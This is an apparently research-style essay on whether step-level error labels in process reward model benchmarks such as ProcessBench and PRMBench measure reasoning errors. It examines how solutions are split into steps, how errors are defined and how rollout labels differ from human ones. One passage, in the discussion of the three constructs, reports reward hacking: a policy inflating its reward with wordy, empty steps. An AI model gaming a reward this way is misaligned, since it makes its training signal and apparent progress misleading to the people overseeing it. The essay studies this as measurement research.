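# Construct validity of step-level error labels in process reward model benchmarks

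## Process reward models, step labels and the meaning of construct validity

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning, usually a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. For a problem p and steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, an outcome reward model computes only R(p, s₀…sₙ₋₁), while a PRM computes R(p, s₀…sᵢ) for every i. Researchers train many PRMs on step labels, which are judgments of individual steps, and test them on benchmarks whose labels mark where a solution goes wrong. The benchmark labels have construct validity, a term from psychological testing, to the extent that they capture the errors that matter.

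The case for scoring steps starts from the fact that a model can reach the right final answer by bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked human labellers to judge each step of model-written solutions. They released about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as PRM800K, and much later work builds on this dataset.

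One of the two main uses of PRMs is choosing among sampled solutions. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Because a PRM scores each step, the step scores have to be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the solution's score drops to 0.08. With this rule, their PRM picked a solution with the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. It also beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote at every N they tried. The two reward models had different training data, which makes their results harder to compare, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment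 that used identical solutions and varied only the kind of supervision.

The other use of a PRM is in training the policy, the model that writes the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many solutions, each earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded text more probable. A check of the final answer supplies one reward at the end, however long the solution. A PRM supplies one at each step, so in principle the algorithm can credit the good steps of a failed attempt and penalise the bad steps of a lucky one. The evidence for PRMs is weaker in training than in selection. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection when reliable step scores exist. In online reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own fresh output,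 they find the advantage less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better. Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the policy, so their result concerns selection only.

A critic model is a general language model prompted to read a solution and find the error. It does similar work to a PRM without special training, and the benchmarks below test both.

### One labelled solution

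*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest erroneous step in each solution, if there is one. A model under test must return the index of that step, or −1 if every step is correct.

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) mostly started from correct solutions and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to introduce eight planned kinds of error, including redundancy. A ninth category contains error-free alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, and it tests how well a model judges every step, not only the first bad one.

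In the ProcessBench item "math-22", the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a solution in five steps, which the benchmark numbers from 0.

| Step | Content of the step | Status under the label "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding any multiple of 360° to θ leaves cos θ unchanged. | correct |
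| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, hence cos 568° = cos 208°. | correct |
| 2 | n must not exceed 180. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | first error |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | no verdict |
| 4 | The answer is n = 28. | no verdict |

Step 2 is right that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but it uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ) where the correct identity is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, the step gets the sign wrong. The value of cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The correct identity gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so the answer is n = 152.

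A PRM outputs five scores in this example, and the tester uses a threshold to convert them into an index. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), which still uses ProcessBench, takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the predicted error. Under this rule, scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.35 would become the index 2 and count as a hit.

Hardly anyone would dispute this label. The problem is adding up 3,400 such hits and misses and treating the total as a measure of how well a model recognises bad reasoning.

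### Construct, validity and reliability

Psychologists face the same problem when they test for anxiety. The test yields a number, but nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to check it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for a postulated attribute like this, which the tester assumes is reflected in test performance.

In their example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation needs no further justification if X is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with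 social class or vocational aim. Construct validation means collecting evidence like this, which fits anxiety and makes ambition an unlikely interpretation.

Like test X, a ProcessBench score needs no defence as a report of agreement with the annotators, but using it to measure the ability to recognise faulty reasoning, or a PRM's worth in training, requires justification. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings serve as the standard for a test of "compulsive rigidity", and who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The ratings turn out to be one more fallible sample of the trait. Step labels are also fallible measurements, made by the annotators.

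*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science, and argues that people in the field tend to confuse a construct with the procedure used to measure it. One of its examples is a type of model that US health-care programmes use to find the patients who most need extra care. These models predict future costs, because costs are recorded and need is not. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness, so one such model underestimated the needs of Black patients, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

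Reliability is the degree to which the same thing, measured again or by someone else, gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach liken it to precision in statistics and liken validity to the absence of bias. If someone measures height with a shaky hand, the errors are random, and the average of many readings comes close to the true height. If the first centimetre of the ruler is missing, every reading is wrong by the same amount and averaging does not help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Three annotators who misread their instructions in the same way can agree perfectly on wrong labels. Jacobs and Wallach set agreement between raters aside as less relevant to the quantitative models they study, but it is the obvious form of reliability to check for human step labels.

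Whether a measure lacks validity or reliability also affects what to do about it. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), discussing tests of bias in language models, argues that a measure with poor validity may still work for another purpose, whereas one with poor reliability may only need better execution, with no change to the theory of the construct. Step labels could easily be good for one purpose and poor for another.

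*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the construct validity of a language-model benchmark as the degree to which its score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets ("phenomenon" is the paper's word for the construct). On this definition, whether a dataset is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The paper breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim, any of which can be faulty. For ProcessBench, the phenomenon is the ability to identify erroneous steps, the task is to return an index, and the metric balances success on faulty solutions against success on fully correct ones. The claims range from "this PRM misses errors" to doubts about whole methods of producing training data.

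Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles with a team of 29 experts. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested concept. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, so it is not unusual for a benchmark's labels to go unexamined.

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, of which four do most of the work for step labels.

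- *Content validity* is coverage: the items and labels should take in the whole construct and nothing foreign to it. A benchmark made only of arithmetic slips would fail as a test of reasoning errors in general.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If ProcessBench and PRMBench both measure error detection, they should rank PRMs in a similar order. Agreement with a measure that nobody has validated proves little, however, since both may share a flaw.
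- *Discriminant validity* is separation from things that the score should not track. In the two easier ProcessBench subsets a large share of the first errors fall in steps 0 to 3, so one would want to know that a PRM does not gain points merely by scoring early steps low.
- *Predictive validity* is success in forecasting outcomes that are not part of the test. For a PRM the obvious outcomes are the accuracy of best-of-N selection and the quality of the policy after training.

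Validity is a matter of degree, and a benchmark can do well on coverage but badly on prediction.

### Three things a wrong step could be

Before anyone can collect such evidence there has to be a construct, and "this step is wrong" could refer to at least three.

An error label on a step could mean that the step is incorrect, either because it is false or because nothing before it justifies it. Teachers ordinarily mark homework this way.

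An error label could mean that the step lowers the chance of reaching the right answer. Let the value Vᵢ be the probability that the policy, continuing from steps 0 to i, ends with the right answer. Step i is wrong in this sense if Vᵢ is lower than Vᵢ₋₁. Nobody can observe V directly, but one can estimate it by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many succeed, which yields a rollout label. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM, learned from labels of this kind. These labels estimate Vᵢ, not the drop from Vᵢ₋₁, so a step that doesn't lower the chance of success still gets a low value if that chance was already low.

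Or it could be about the training effect: a reward for the step would teach the policy something bad.

The three often coincide, as they do on math-22, but they can differ. The cosine problem can also illustrate cases where they differ, although the last three rows below are invented.

| Step | False or unjustified? | Lowers the chance of a right answer? | Bad to reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°), as in math-22 | yes | yes, unless the policy notices | yes |
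| The same false identity again, to turn cos 28° into cos 152° | yes | no: the two sign errors cancel and n = 152 comes out | yes |
| cos 568° = 2cos² 284° − 1 | no | probably, for a weak policy | unclear |
| A fourth reminder that n is an integer | no | hardly | yes, if every step earns its own reward |

Real solutions also reach right answers through false steps. Zheng and colleagues balanced their sample so that half the solutions in each subset had the right final answer, then counted how many of those contained an erroneous step. The share was 3.5% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 51.8% for the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. These figures show that a right final answer is poor evidence of correct steps on hard problems, and rollout labels are based on right final answers. They do not prove that the false steps left the chance of success unchanged, since a solution can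 reach the right answer despite a step that usually prevents it. Conversely, Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of reaching the right answer.

The three constructs also depend on different things. Whether cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) does not depend on the policy or the training algorithm. Value depends on the policy, because a strong model might notice the slip in step 2 and recover where a weak one would carry on to 28. Zheng and colleagues raise this dependence as an objection to rollout labels. The training effect depends on the algorithm as well. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of reward hacking in which a policy raises its reward with wordy, empty steps, without solving problems better. It cites Cheng and colleagues, who argue that summing the step rewards encourages this and propose using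 the minimum instead. The fourth reminder that n is an integer adds to the policy's reward under a sum, but not under a minimum if some other step scores lower. Because the step is the same in both cases, an annotator could not determine its training effect by reading the solution.

ProcessBench's written error rule is meant to assess correctness and covers mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors. Most of PRMBench's categories have the same purpose, but PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, even though Song and colleagues say that redundancy does not affect correctness. The redundancy label makes more sense as a judgement about what a policy should learn to avoid.

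Many PRMs are trained to predict value but tested on correctness. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, while a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. They take the gap as a reason to doubt rollout labels, and they may be right. But the two PRMs start from different base models, and some gap would be likely even with the same one, because Math-Shepherd was trained to predict success and ProcessBench tests it on correctness. The score alone does not show how much of the shortfall comes from poor prediction and how much from the difference in construct.

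## How a solution is divided into steps

A language model writes a solution as a string of tokens (words and word fragments), and someone must choose a rule for dividing it into steps before the steps can be labeled. The rule determines how much reasoning each label covers and where a PRM produces its scores. For example, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained for comparison on ProcessBench learned to judge each step at the blank line that ends it.

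### Line breaks and markers

The simplest rule starts a new step at every blank line, so anyone with the text can reproduce the division exactly. However, models use blank lines in different ways, and even one model varies from solution to solution. In the raw output of the twelve open models used to generate ProcessBench's solutions, Zheng and colleagues found some solutions split into many short, logically incomplete pieces, while others had several separate inferences in a single long paragraph.

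In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number and length of steps can differ between models when solutions are split at blank lines. Their reinforcement learning method, RECAP, gives more credit to the steps on which later steps depend. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that does not think at length before answering, the split gave about 16 steps per solution, with about 77 tokens in each. They also split 128 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that writes long chains of reasoning. The median solution had 174 fragments, and the median fragment had 22 tokens, roughly a short sentence or one equation. The most fragmented solution had 447 fragments.

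RECAP uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to list which earlier steps each step depends on. The list takes about 18 tokens per step, so it reaches the 4,096-token output limit at about 227 steps. With solutions cut into so many fragments, about 29% of the lists were unusable. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of steps. They keep the blank-line cuts in solutions under the maximum, and in longer ones they merge adjacent short steps until the solution fits.

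They tried 14 values for the maximum on the same solutions. Haiku's annotation succeeded every time for values up to 100, 98% of the time at 150 and 79.6% at 250, compared with 71.1% without merging. In a short training experiment, maximums of 50, 100 and 150 gave accuracies of 61.4%, 59.6% and 59.0% on held-out problems. They chose 50, which makes the average step about 155 tokens long.

This is good evidence that merging repaired the annotation, but weak evidence that longer steps are better for learning. Each run had only four training steps, and none used unmerged text. With about 510 test problems, the sampling error on each accuracy is around 2 percentage points, about as large as the differences in accuracy. The procedure also does not check whether a merged block is a single inference. The finest cuts were ruled out because Haiku could not write long enough lists.

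A solution can also be split at explicit markers instead of blank lines, such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" or a heading above each stage. This works only while the model keeps writing the markers. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) object in *PRPO* that the method generalises poorly to models that have not learned to write a marker at every stage. Markers also don't control the size of a step, since a model can put half a proof under one heading.

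### Rewriting by a language model

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues replaced every line break in the original solutions with a space, then asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, to insert blank lines without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed. The annotators then labelled the reformatted text.

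Their published example is a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct to a problem about the ellipse (x − 6)²/25 + (y − 3)²/9 = 1, which asks for the focus with the larger x-coordinate. In the original, blank lines produce eleven blocks. The first is an unfinished sentence announcing the standard form of an ellipse, the second is the equation itself, and the third starts with "where" and explains the symbols. It would be hard to say whether the first block is correct, because it doesn't yet claim much. The reformatted version has four paragraphs:

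1. The equation is in standard form, with centre (6, 3), a = 5 and b = 3.
2. The foci lie on the major axis at a distance of √(a² − b²) from the centre, which here is 4.
3. The major axis is horizontal, so the foci are (2, 3) and (10, 3).
4. The focus with the larger x-coordinate is (10, 3), which is the answer.

Each paragraph now makes a claim that a reader can check, but the labels locate errors less precisely. Paragraph 2 contains both a general formula and a calculation, so its label would be the same whether the writer had misremembered the formula or miscalculated 25 − 9.

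The check on final answers can also miss changes. If Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct corrected a sign in the middle of a solution and the final answer stayed the same, the solution would remain in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues remark that altered content may not matter for their purposes. This is true for the labels, since the annotators judged the rewritten text. The alterations matter more for the claim that the solutions are natural model output, but at under 0.5% the effect is small. Reproducibility is a bigger concern for anyone adding new solutions, because a different model or prompt could put the breaks elsewhere.

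After reformatting, the average number of steps in ProcessBench ranges from 5.1 for correct solutions to GSM8K problems to 8.9 for erroneous solutions to OlympiadBench problems. In a survey of PRMs by a different team, Zheng and colleagues give overall averages of 7.1 steps for ProcessBench and 13.4 for PRMBench. The 7.1 matches the unweighted mean of ProcessBench's eight group averages, and weighting the groups by size gives about 7.6. Either way, PRMBench solutions have nearly twice as many steps on average. It is unclear from these averages whether PRMBench's solutions are longer or are divided into smaller steps.

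### Cuts at points of uncertainty

Other rules ignore the layout and look for places where the model was unsure what to write next. At each position k, a language model gives a probability p to every token that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities is

Eₖ = −Σᵢ p(xₖ,ᵢ) log p(xₖ,ᵢ),

which is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Ding and colleagues cut each solution at its five highest peaks of entropy, with at least ten tokens between cuts, and use a PRM to score the pieces. They cite earlier work which found that the peaks often fall on words such as "however" and "wait", where one deduction gives way to the next. AdaptiveStep, a method covered in the survey of PRMs, likewise adjusts the size of steps according to the model's confidence.

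These rules need token probabilities as well as the text. Someone with only a transcript would have to choose a model to supply the probabilities, and different models could produce different cuts. Entropy can also be high simply because several wordings would work equally well, such as "so", "thus" and "hence". Ding and colleagues always make five cuts, so a solution is divided into six pieces whether it has 200 tokens or 2,000.

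One experiment provides evidence that the position of the cuts between steps matters. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PRM scores added to a reward for the final answer, and compared three rules for placing the cuts by the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (prompt with four worked examples) | 49.8% |
| Final-answer reward only | 61.2% |
| With PRM scores, random cuts | 2.4% |
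| With PRM scores, evenly spaced cuts | 29.8% |
| With PRM scores, entropy cuts | 64.4% |

With random or evenly spaced cuts, the PRM scores made results much worse. One likely reason is that many pieces ended in the middle of a sentence or formula, so the PRM had no complete claim to judge. But an accuracy of 2.4% means that training collapsed, so the results partly reflect how fragile this training algorithm is. The comparison also leaves out cuts at blank lines, the ordinary rule, so it cannot show whether entropy-based cuts are better.

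### The cosine problem, divided four ways

The solution to the cosine item, math-22, has five steps in ProcessBench, and the first error is the false identity in step 2. The table below keeps every word of that solution and changes only the step boundaries. The share of erroneous steps counts only the step with the first error. For a solution with n steps, there are n + 1 possible answers, including "no error", so a uniform random guess is right with probability 1/(n + 1).

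| Division | Steps | Index of first error | Share of erroneous steps | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–1 merged, steps 2–4 merged | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Step 0 alone, steps 1–2 merged, steps 3–4 merged | 3 | 1 | 33% | 25% |
| ProcessBench's division | 5 | 2 | 20% | 17% |
| Roughly one claim per step | 11 | 5 | 9% | 8% |

The last row splits step 2 into three pieces (the reminder that n is at most 180, the false identity, and its application to 208°) and each of the remaining steps into two.

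The index is 1 in both of the first two rows, but it refers to different text in each. In the three-step version, the erroneous step includes the correct reduction of 568° to 208°, so a low reward for the step would also discourage a correct calculation. In the eleven-step version, the false identity and its application to 208° are separate steps, and a benchmark that labels every step needs a rule for whether the second is a new error. Two annotators who agree about what went wrong could also name different steps, 5 and 6, whereas in the five-step version both would answer 2.

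Long steps also cause a problem for rollout labels. If a step contains both an error and its correction, the continuations sampled after it start from a sound position, so the label does not reflect the error.

The number of steps can also affect which solution best-of-N selection picks. If the step scores are multiplied and every step gets 0.95, a solution split into five steps scores 0.77, while the same text scores 0.90 if split into two steps and 0.57 if split into eleven. A real PRM would probably give shorter steps higher scores, since each has less room for error, but this may not offset the effect of multiplying more scores.

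In real data, a rate per step can also differ a good deal from a rate per token. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning was a dead end, meaning that no chain of dependencies linked it to the final answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to Haiku's annotations, 25.3% of its steps were dead ends, but these contained only 17.2% of the tokens because they tended to be short. An error rate per step would likewise differ from the rate per token if errors were concentrated in short or long steps.

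The chance of guessing the right step at random also varies within ProcessBench. Of the erroneous solutions, 33.9% from OlympiadBench have ten or more steps, compared with 3.4% from GSM8K. Having more steps to choose from could therefore explain some of the drop in scores on harder problems, but the differences in chance are too small to explain most of it. On a raw solution of 174 fragments, a random guess would be right about 0.6% of the time.

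Counting operations instead of pieces of text avoids relying on the boundaries between steps. For a separate analysis, Zhou and colleagues had annotators manually count the operations in a subset of solutions, where an operation is a minimal action that moves the solution forward, such as recalling a fact, substituting a value or doing a calculation. By that standard, step 2 of the cosine solution contains three operations, of which only the first is faulty: recalling an identity, substituting 208° and computing −28°. Operations are closer to what people ordinarily mean by a step of reasoning, but someone has to read and interpret every solution to find them.

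### What training does to the boundaries

Unlike the fixed solutions in a benchmark, a policy's solutions can change in layout during training. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) observed this in *ExpRL* with a method that rewards partial progress. A language model judge compares progressively longer prefixes of a solution with a reference solution, and each segment earns credit according to how much it raises or lowers the judge's score. Segments end at a `###` heading marker, which Xiang and colleagues chose because their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already wrote it between steps. About 98.3% of the base model's solutions contained at least one marker.

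After training with these step rewards, the headings nearly disappeared, and many solutions had one or none. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to length clipping, their rule that any solution longer than 16,384 tokens gets a reward of zero. When they trained without the rule, solutions kept a much broader range of step counts. But that run also used a different model, a version of Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

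The loss of headings undermines the step-level reward. If sₜ is the judge's score after segment t and T is the number of segments, the credit is sₜ − sₜ₋₁ for each segment after the first and s₁ − s_T for the first. When a solution has only one segment, s₁ equals s_T and the credit is zero however good or bad the solution is, so the reward cannot guide a policy that has stopped dividing its solutions into steps. The policy still improved overall, from 51.5% to 57.5% on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems.

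Differences in how solutions are divided also limit what we can infer from a benchmark score. A PRM may locate errors well in paragraphs of the size ProcessBench uses, but in training it may have to score 22-token fragments or an undivided page.

### Fixed and flexible cuts

The survey of PRMs by Zheng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that any single rule for dividing solutions into steps suits every task. It points out that a step in a mathematical derivation differs fundamentally from a step in the execution of a program, so PRMs need readapting for each new kind of task. Outcome reward models avoid this problem because they don't need steps. The survey also reports that step lengths vary within mathematics, with a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens in PRM800K. It attributes better judgments from PRMs to AdaptiveStep's flexible step boundaries.

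Flexible step boundaries may well be better for training or search, where nobody has to compare step indices between laboratories. In a benchmark, the answer "2" is meaningful only if everyone divides the solution into the same steps. Annotators also cannot apply a common standard if one judges half-sentences and another judges whole arguments. If an entropy rule set the boundaries, the right answer would depend on which model supplied the probabilities. A somewhat arbitrary fixed division is therefore easier to defend in a benchmark than a more natural one that others cannot reproduce.

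The same solutions can also be divided differently. Merging steps requires almost no new labelling. If step 2 contains the first error and someone merges steps 1 and 2, the merged step contains the first error. The exception is a step that annotators marked wrong for lacking a justification that the next step supplies, because merging those two steps could remove the error. Anyone could merge neighbouring steps throughout ProcessBench, run the PRMs again and check whether their ranking changes. If it changed much, paragraph size would be a serious rival explanation for the original scores. Splitting steps takes more work, because annotators would have to say which part contains the error. Labels that marked the exact words of the error, instead of the paragraph around them, would still apply however the solution was divided.

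## What makes a step count as wrong

Once the step boundaries are fixed, annotators need a rule for calling a step wrong. Plain mistakes, such as the false identity in math-22, are wrong under all the published rules. The rules differ on false steps that turn out to be harmless, and they give little guidance on missing justifications.

### The written rules

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to look for four types of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a concept or the problem, and completeness errors are omissions of a condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs to be valid. Zheng and colleagues said the list was not exhaustive and told annotators to rely on their own expertise for other errors.

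Relying on expert judgment lets a mathematician mark an error that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the annotators' own standards of rigour part of the definition. Zheng and colleagues considered it intractable to sort errors by type, so they did not ask annotators to record types. In math-22, for example, the false identity could be a misapplied formula or a misunderstanding of cosine's symmetry. Without recorded types, readers cannot tell from the labels how much of the benchmark consists of arithmetic slips and how much consists of gaps in arguments.

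*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses an older rule. Annotators compared model-written solutions to GSM8K problems with a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", which is a step that is incorrect or that has to be undone to reach the correct solution. Under the second condition, a true step can count as a mistake. If a problem asks for an exact total and the writer notes that $2.96 is about $3 and continues with $3, the statement is true, but the writer has to go back to $2.96 to get the right answer.

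*Step-KTO* (2025), a training method that uses a positive or negative verdict on each step, has a narrower rule. Its prompt instructs a language model to label a step "negative" only if it is clearly incorrect and also stops the solution from progressing, whereas Uesato and colleagues require only one of their two conditions. The rounding step is therefore a major mistake under the older rule but not a negative step in *Step-KTO*, because it is not incorrect. The rules also differ on a second false cosine identity that cancels the first and gives n = 152. Taken on its own, that step is incorrect, so it meets the older rule's first condition, but it hardly stops the solution from progressing.

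### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labels need no written criteria for errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give a language model, which they call the completer, the problem and the solution up to step i. The completer writes N continuations, which end in the answers a₁, …, a_N. With a* as the known correct answer, the label for step i is one of the following:

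soft label: yᵢ = (number of answers aⱼ equal to a*) / N

hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates Vᵢ, the completer's chance of success after step i. Math-Shepherd trained on hard labels with N = 8, mainly because a language model can learn a binary label without changes to its design.

Suppose a strong model continues from the false step cos 208° = cos(−28°), notices that the two cosines have opposite signs, and recovers in 6 of 8 continuations. Suppose also that a weak model continues from the true step cos 568° = 2cos² 284° − 1, gets lost in the algebra, and fails in 7 of 8. The rules then give these labels:

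| Rule | False step, 6 of 8 succeed | True step, 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench criteria | erroneous | correct |
| Uesato and colleagues | erroneous | correct |
| *Step-KTO* | depends on whether the written solution recovers | positive |
| Soft rollout label | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Hard rollout label | 1 (good) | 1 (good) |
| Rollout label that requires at least half to succeed | good | bad |

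The false step gets a much higher soft label than the true one. Both get the same good hard label, but the true step gets it because of a single success. If the weak model's real success rate is 1 in 8, all eight continuations will fail about 34% of the time, and the true step will then get a 0.

Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step counts as correct mislabels more of the correct steps on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training samples. Their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, both on ProcessBench and at selecting answers, so they recommend labeling a step correct if any continuation succeeds.

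Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem either. With N samples, a step with success rate V gets a hard label of "good" with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N. For a false step from which the completer recovers one time in ten, this is 34% with 4 samples, 57% with 8 and 99.9% with 64. More samples make the soft label a better estimate of V, but they push the hard label towards "good" for every step from which the completer can recover. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate at N = 4 but became less accurate as N grew, which they attribute to false positives.

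The label therefore depends on the sampling budget as well as on the step. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that combine text and images, adds two more factors, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the completer. It keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This filter would remove the false cosine step if only the strong completer recovered from it, but not if both did.

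### Right answers with wrong steps

Rollout labels rely on correct final answers, which become weaker evidence of correct steps as problems get harder. Among ProcessBench solutions that reach the correct final answer, the share with a wrong step rises from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Hard rollout labels can miss the errors in such solutions. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. In each, the model that wrote the solution reached the right answer after the wrong step, so its chance of success from that step was above zero. With that model as the completer and enough samples, hard labeling would mark all 521 of those steps as good. With eight samples, it might mark some of them as wrong, but only because none of the eight happened to reach the right answer.

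PRMs trained on such labels do miss these errors. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same base model, one on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on PRM800K's human labels. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on rollout labels located the error in 1.2% of cases, and the one trained on human labels located it in 28.2%.

These shares are specific to the models tested and may differ for other models on the same problems. ProcessBench's solutions come from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024, and newer models may make fewer such errors. The rise with difficulty seems more general, since Zheng and colleagues found it for every model they used, and Zhang and colleagues found it again when they hand-checked right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

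Training also affects how often solutions with correct final answers contain errors. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found errors in 19.8% of such solutions from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right, and in 11.4% from a model trained to imitate human solutions. These estimates are rough, since the first model's figure is 7.9% if both raters must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough.

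In one of their examples, a leaking boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet it travels. The shore is 80 feet away, so the answer is 16 litres. The model writes 0.2 litres for every 10 feet instead of every foot, then turns this into 0.2 litres per second and concludes that the boat has taken on 1.6 litres. It then gives 16 as the final answer. Because 16 is correct, checking only the final answer doesn't reveal that the written solution arrives at a different number.

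### How rollout labels differ from human ones

Math-Shepherd's low score on ProcessBench could have come from its base model, since the PRM trained on human labels had a different one. Zhang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training PRMs from the same base model on four sets of labels.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
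|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, their own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better than the one trained on the judge's labels on grade-school problems, but much worse on Olympiad problems. This would be expected if the completer usually finishes easy problems correctly but often fails on hard ones even when the steps so far are correct. The rollout-trained PRM also flagged errors in 45.6% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 4.6% for the judge-trained one. ProcessBench favours labels made to assess correctness, so the table doesn't show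 that rollout labels are useless for other purposes.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the first step with no successful continuation to the first error marked by ProcessBench's human annotators. They used four open models as completers, with eight continuations per step. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to see how often it succeeded.

When the rollouts placed the error too early, most often the completer rarely solved the problem at all and failed even when given correct steps. They placed it too late when the completer could repair the first mistake, so that all its continuations failed only after further mistakes. For the more capable Qwen completer, these late labels were concentrated on problems that it usually solved. Even on those problems, the rollouts often placed the error close to the correct step but missed it, usually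 by being late, and ProcessBench gives credit only for the exact step.

*SCAN* corrects for the completer's ability by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate from scratch, capping the result at 1. In the worked case, if the weak model solves the cosine problem 12.5% of the time, the true step's label rises from 0.125 to 1. But dividing by a number below 1 can only raise a label, so the false step's label also rises, from 0.75 to 0.83 if the strong model solves the problem 90% of the time. *SCAN* therefore also softens the labels of steps just before the apparent error, on the assumption that the real error is probably nearby.

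*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses false steps more directly by comparing hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K's test set. Seven Qwen2.5 models wrote the continuations, and the accuracy of the hard labels ranged from 61% to 67%. Larger general models did not produce better labels. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter general model had an F1 of 0.549, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 0.698.

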